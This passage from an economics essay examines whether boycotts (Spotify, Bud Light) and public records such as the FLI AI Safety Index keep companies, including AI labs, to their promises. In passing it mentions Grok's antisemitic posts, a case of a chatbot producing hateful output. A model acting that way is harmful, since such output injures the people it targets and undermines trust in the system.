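Liaukonytė and colleagues found even less effect at Spotify, the music streaming service. In January 2022 the musician Neil Young demanded that it remove his songs because it would not restrict misinformation about COVID-19 on Joe Rogan's podcast. Spotify's share price fell by 12% at about the same time, and many websites explained how to cancel. In *Rejoinder* (2023), the researchers report that boycott posts on Twitter died out within two weeks. Card payments from a panel of 1.56 million Americans showed that the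 number of paying subscribers kept growing at the same rate over the eight weeks after the scandal. The data did not cover people who listened for free, who may have reacted more.

Like Spotify customers, people who subscribe to chatbots pay monthly and mostly use the service in private, but they switch companies fairly readily.

A broader study by Jacob Conway and Levi Boxell found longer-lasting effects. They examined 116 occasions on which a company took a controversial social position, using data from a card network that covers about 20% of US consumer spending. BFI's *Consuming Values* (2026), a University of Chicago research brief, gives the estimates for a position that a quarter of consumers had heard about. In the first month, donors who opposed the position spent about 12% less at the company, while donors who agreed with it spent about 19% more. Both effects faded but were still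 detectable a year later. People who donate to causes probably hold stronger views than most customers.

Gains and losses partly cancelled out, so the company's total revenue rose by only about 3%. Total sales can look normal while some customers stay away and others replace them. At an AI company, the customers who left might be those who cared most about safety. Sales would recover, but fewer of the remaining customers would object the next time.

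### Why Bud Light did not recover

In April 2023 the beer brand Bud Light ran a promotion with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, and conservatives called for a boycott. Sales in the week ending 15 April were 17% lower than a year earlier. MPR News, which reported the drop in *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023), noted in the headline that such boycotts are often short-lived.

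The Bud Light boycott had a lasting effect on sales. In a panel of 150,000 American households, the brand's sales were about 28% below their usual level in the first three months of the boycott and 32% below in the last quarter of 2023. Its share of beer sales in US stores fell from over 10% in February 2023 to 6.5% in early July 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Sales had not fully recovered about three years after the boycott began (Valinsky, *Beer sales are struggling. Anheuser-Busch isn’t*).

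Unlike Goya's core customers, Bud Light's regular buyers joined the boycott. In *The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026), the economist Aljoscha Janssen studied 585 households that had bought at least 18 litres of Bud Light in each of the two previous years. These households cut their Bud Light purchases by about 160 ounces (roughly 13 cans) a month, or 34–37%. They bought 70–90 ounces more of other beer, and their total alcohol purchases fell.

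Several differences may explain why this boycott lasted when others did not:

- **Close substitutes.** Coors Light and Miller Light stood on the same shelf, and many drinkers could barely taste the difference. Goya's spice blends were harder to replace than its canned beans, and Spotify's users had playlists to lose.
- **Visible use.** People drink beer in front of friends, who may comment on the brand. Bud Light's social drinkers were more likely to give it up than people who mostly drank in private. Few people know which beans or music service a friend pays for.
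- **The customers' politics.** Bud Light sold about equally well in Republican and Democratic areas, so a dispute could offend a large share of its buyers. A brand whose customers mostly agree with it has less to fear.

Shops and bars then made the loss harder to reverse. Because Bud Light was selling badly, they gave it less shelf space and fewer taps, so even people who had never joined the boycott, or had forgotten it, saw less of the beer and could end up buying another brand. This probably explains why the decline in Democratic counties, initially smaller than in Republican ones, grew over time.

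These explanations came after the boycott, and nobody can test them by rerunning it with one of the differences removed, but they suggest what to look for in AI. Leading models are often close substitutes, which makes a lasting change possible, though private use makes it less likely. The nearest equivalent of shelf space is a place on an employer's list of approved suppliers or in a coding tool's default settings. If a code editor's default model is replaced with another company's, most new users will probably keep the new default, whether or not they know why it changed.

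Some developers' reactions have lasted too. Unity's share of entries in a large game-making contest was still well below its old level a year after the fee announcement, and OpenTofu was releasing new versions three years after Terraform's licence change.

A lasting boycott of one product may do little harm to its owner. Valinsky found that Anheuser-Busch InBev, which makes Bud Light, was doing better than its competitors and that its shares were near a five-year high. The company also owned Michelob Ultra, which had become the best-selling beer in America. Google and Meta also have large businesses that would survive a long boycott of their chatbots.

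### What fading does to the incentive

The earlier condition for keeping a promise assumed that all the lost customers return on the same day. It is more realistic to let them drift back. If the lost profit shrinks at a rate of λ (lambda) per year, the company's expected loss from breaking a promise is

p × s × M / (r + λ)

As before, p is the chance of blame, s is the share of profit lost at first, M is yearly profit and r is the discount rate. The rate λ equals ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the half-life, the number of years it takes for half of the lost profit to return. The formula adds r and λ because both reduce the cost of a future loss. The company cares less about a loss three years away, and by then the customer may have come back.

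The table again uses the hypothetical $10bn company, with a 50% chance of blame, an initial loss of 5% of profit and a 10% discount rate. The last column shows how likely blame would have to be for the company to give up a $100m gain.

| Half-life of the lost profit | Expected loss | Chance of blame needed to outweigh a $100m gain |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | $87m | 57% |
| One year | $315m | 16% |
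| Three years | $755m | 7% |

With a three-month half-life, the company would break its promise for $100m, since it expects to lose only $87m. With a one-year half-life, it would lose more than three times what it gained. Whether breaking the promise is profitable therefore depends heavily on the half-life, which few managers can know in advance.

Customers also differ in how long they stay away. Suppose 90% of the lost profit has a half-life of three months and the other 10% has a half-life of three years. The expected loss is then about $154m, and the slow-returning 10% accounts for nearly half of it. That small group would be enough to make the company keep its promise. But about 86% of the lost profit would return within a year, so managers looking back could easily conclude that customers had forgotten and underestimate the cost of the next episode.

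For an AI company, the slow 10% might be businesses that signed long contracts with a competitor or developers who rebuilt their products around another model, and they aren't necessarily the angriest customers.

### How companies help people forget

A company can also try to make people forget sooner. *On the Forgetting of Corporate Irresponsibility* (Mena, Rintamäki and colleagues, 2016) proposes a theory of how this works. In this theory, a serious incident creates a "mnemonic community", a group of people who share a memory of it. The group might include victims, campaigners and former employees, and it keeps the memory alive through "mnemonic traces", which could be documents, films or an annual memorial.

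People tend to forget, but Mena and colleagues argue that companies speed this up through "forgetting work". A company may influence how people experience the event in the short term, for instance by settling claims before a trial produces evidence. It may silence the people who talk about the event most. It may weaken the traces the event leaves, perhaps by contesting the official account or keeping documents sealed. The theory does not measure how often companies use these tactics or how well the tactics work.

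OpenAI's old non-disparagement agreements fit the theory, whatever the company intended, because they gave former employees a strong reason to keep quiet. A company can also revise a promise it no longer wants to keep, and customers who read only the latest version of a safety policy will not know that an earlier one promised more.

Political influence can also help a company make people forget its misconduct. *Forgetting corporate irresponsibility* (2024) examined an oil spill in Michigan's Kalamazoo River and argued that the company responsible used political activities to gain power over the people who remembered, which weakened their voices and other people's memory of the spill.

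Bud Light's owner also sought political friends, though more to win back critics than to make them forget. In June 2026, Bud Light advertisements surrounded the ring at a fight held on the White House lawn for President Trump's 80th birthday. NOTUS's *How Bud Light Won Back MAGA* credits this partly to more lobbying and a new approach to campaign donations. Bud Light's sales had still not fully recovered a few months earlier, so the company may have won back politicians more easily than drinkers.

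Mena and colleagues accept that forgetting a company's mistakes can benefit society as well as the company. If customers held a mistake against a company forever, it would gain nothing from fixing the problem. Ideally, customers would forgive the companies that changed and remember what the others did, but they can tell which are which only if they have some record of what each company did next.

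### Records that outlast memory

A written record of a company's conduct can take the place of customers' memory if customers check it before they buy. Milgrom, North and Weingast developed this idea in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), using a model based on the medieval fairs of Champagne. Two merchants might meet there only once, so a cheated merchant could not punish the cheat by refusing to trade with him again. At a large fair, no one could know every merchant's history.

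In the model, a judge keeps a record of merchants who have failed to pay judgments against them. Before a deal, a merchant pays the judge to check the other merchant's record, and refuses to trade if it shows an unpaid judgment. If one side then cheats, the victim can ask the judge for compensation, but only if he checked the record first. A cheat who refuses to pay goes on the record and loses future trade. Each merchant needs to know only about his current trading partner.

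Milgrom and colleagues recognised that checking a record, reporting a cheat and paying compensation are all burdens on a merchant. The system works because it rewards each step. A merchant checks the record because he cannot claim compensation unless he does, and a cheat pays compensation because his future trade is worth more to him. If merchants had had no reason to consult the list of offenders, it would not have deterred cheating.

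Historians dispute whether the fairs worked this way. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie concluded that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there. They were answering a claim they attribute to Milgrom and colleagues, that the fairs prove trade can flourish without a public legal system. The model may still be right about how records support reputation, but the fairs are weak evidence that records can do so without government enforcement.

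### Scorecards for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. According to a summary of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), one aim is to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers.

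Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since 35 of the indicators came from the previous edition, readers can see how companies have changed. For example, xAI fell from a D to an F in about half a year, while Meta rose from a D to a D+.

The Index also keeps a record of promises that companies might prefer people to forget. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Few customers would have discovered this by comparing old and new policies. People who never opened the report also learned of the finding from articles such as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

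A ranking can soften such criticism, though. Anthropic weakened its pledge and still came first, so a buyer who looked only at the ranking would learn that Anthropic was the best available.

The record has other gaps. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and xAI did not respond for the first time since the first edition. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5 with its hidden limits. Part of the grade also depends on whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A customer who disagrees with that call has reason to discount that part.

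Smaller records can lapse when their authors stop updating them. When the Index appeared in July 2026, Zach Stein-Perlman had not updated AI Lab Watch, which compared companies' efforts to avoid catastrophic risks, or another project, AI Safety Claims, since September 2025. But the research group SaferAI had updated its ratings of companies' safety policies that July. The institute used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research and added newer work, so part of that record survived in another one.

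Governments could fill some of the gaps in incident databases by requiring companies to report their failures. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a new US government group, assigned Emil Michael to set up ways to report AI incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Michael is also the Pentagon official who negotiated the revised contract with OpenAI, so one of the industry's large customers would help design the reporting system.

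### Whether anyone acts on the records

A record restrains a company only if it affects someone's decision. The Index grades companies but does not measure how their customers respond. Researchers could check whether spending on xAI fell after its grade dropped to an F, compared with spending on companies whose grades stayed the same. They would need to account for new models and price changes in the same months, and a single grade change would not be conclusive evidence.

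The grades are also hard to apply to a particular purchase. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the grades do not certify how safely an individual model performs in use. An insurer choosing a model to summarise letters would learn little from them about mistakes in the summaries. It could learn more from them about whether the supplier keeps its promises, which matters if the contract depends on promises the insurer cannot check.

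A powerful buyer can also know a company's record and ignore it. The General Services Administration approved Grok about eleven weeks after the chatbot's antisemitic posts, which had been widely reported. OpenAI gave more weight to an old record when it cited Twitter's broken contract as a reason to cut off Cursor. But that breach had harmed OpenAI itself, whereas most customers have never been harmed by a broken safety pledge.

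Reviewers at businesses and universities already read a supplier's security audit because their vendor reviews require it, even if nobody in the office remembers the supplier's last breach. A shared questionnaire such as HECVAT could also include a question about whether the supplier had weakened a published safety commitment in the past three years. Reviewers could check the answer against the Index in a few minutes. The supplier would have to answer in writing, and if the buyer made that answer part of the contract, a false answer could give the buyer grounds to end it.
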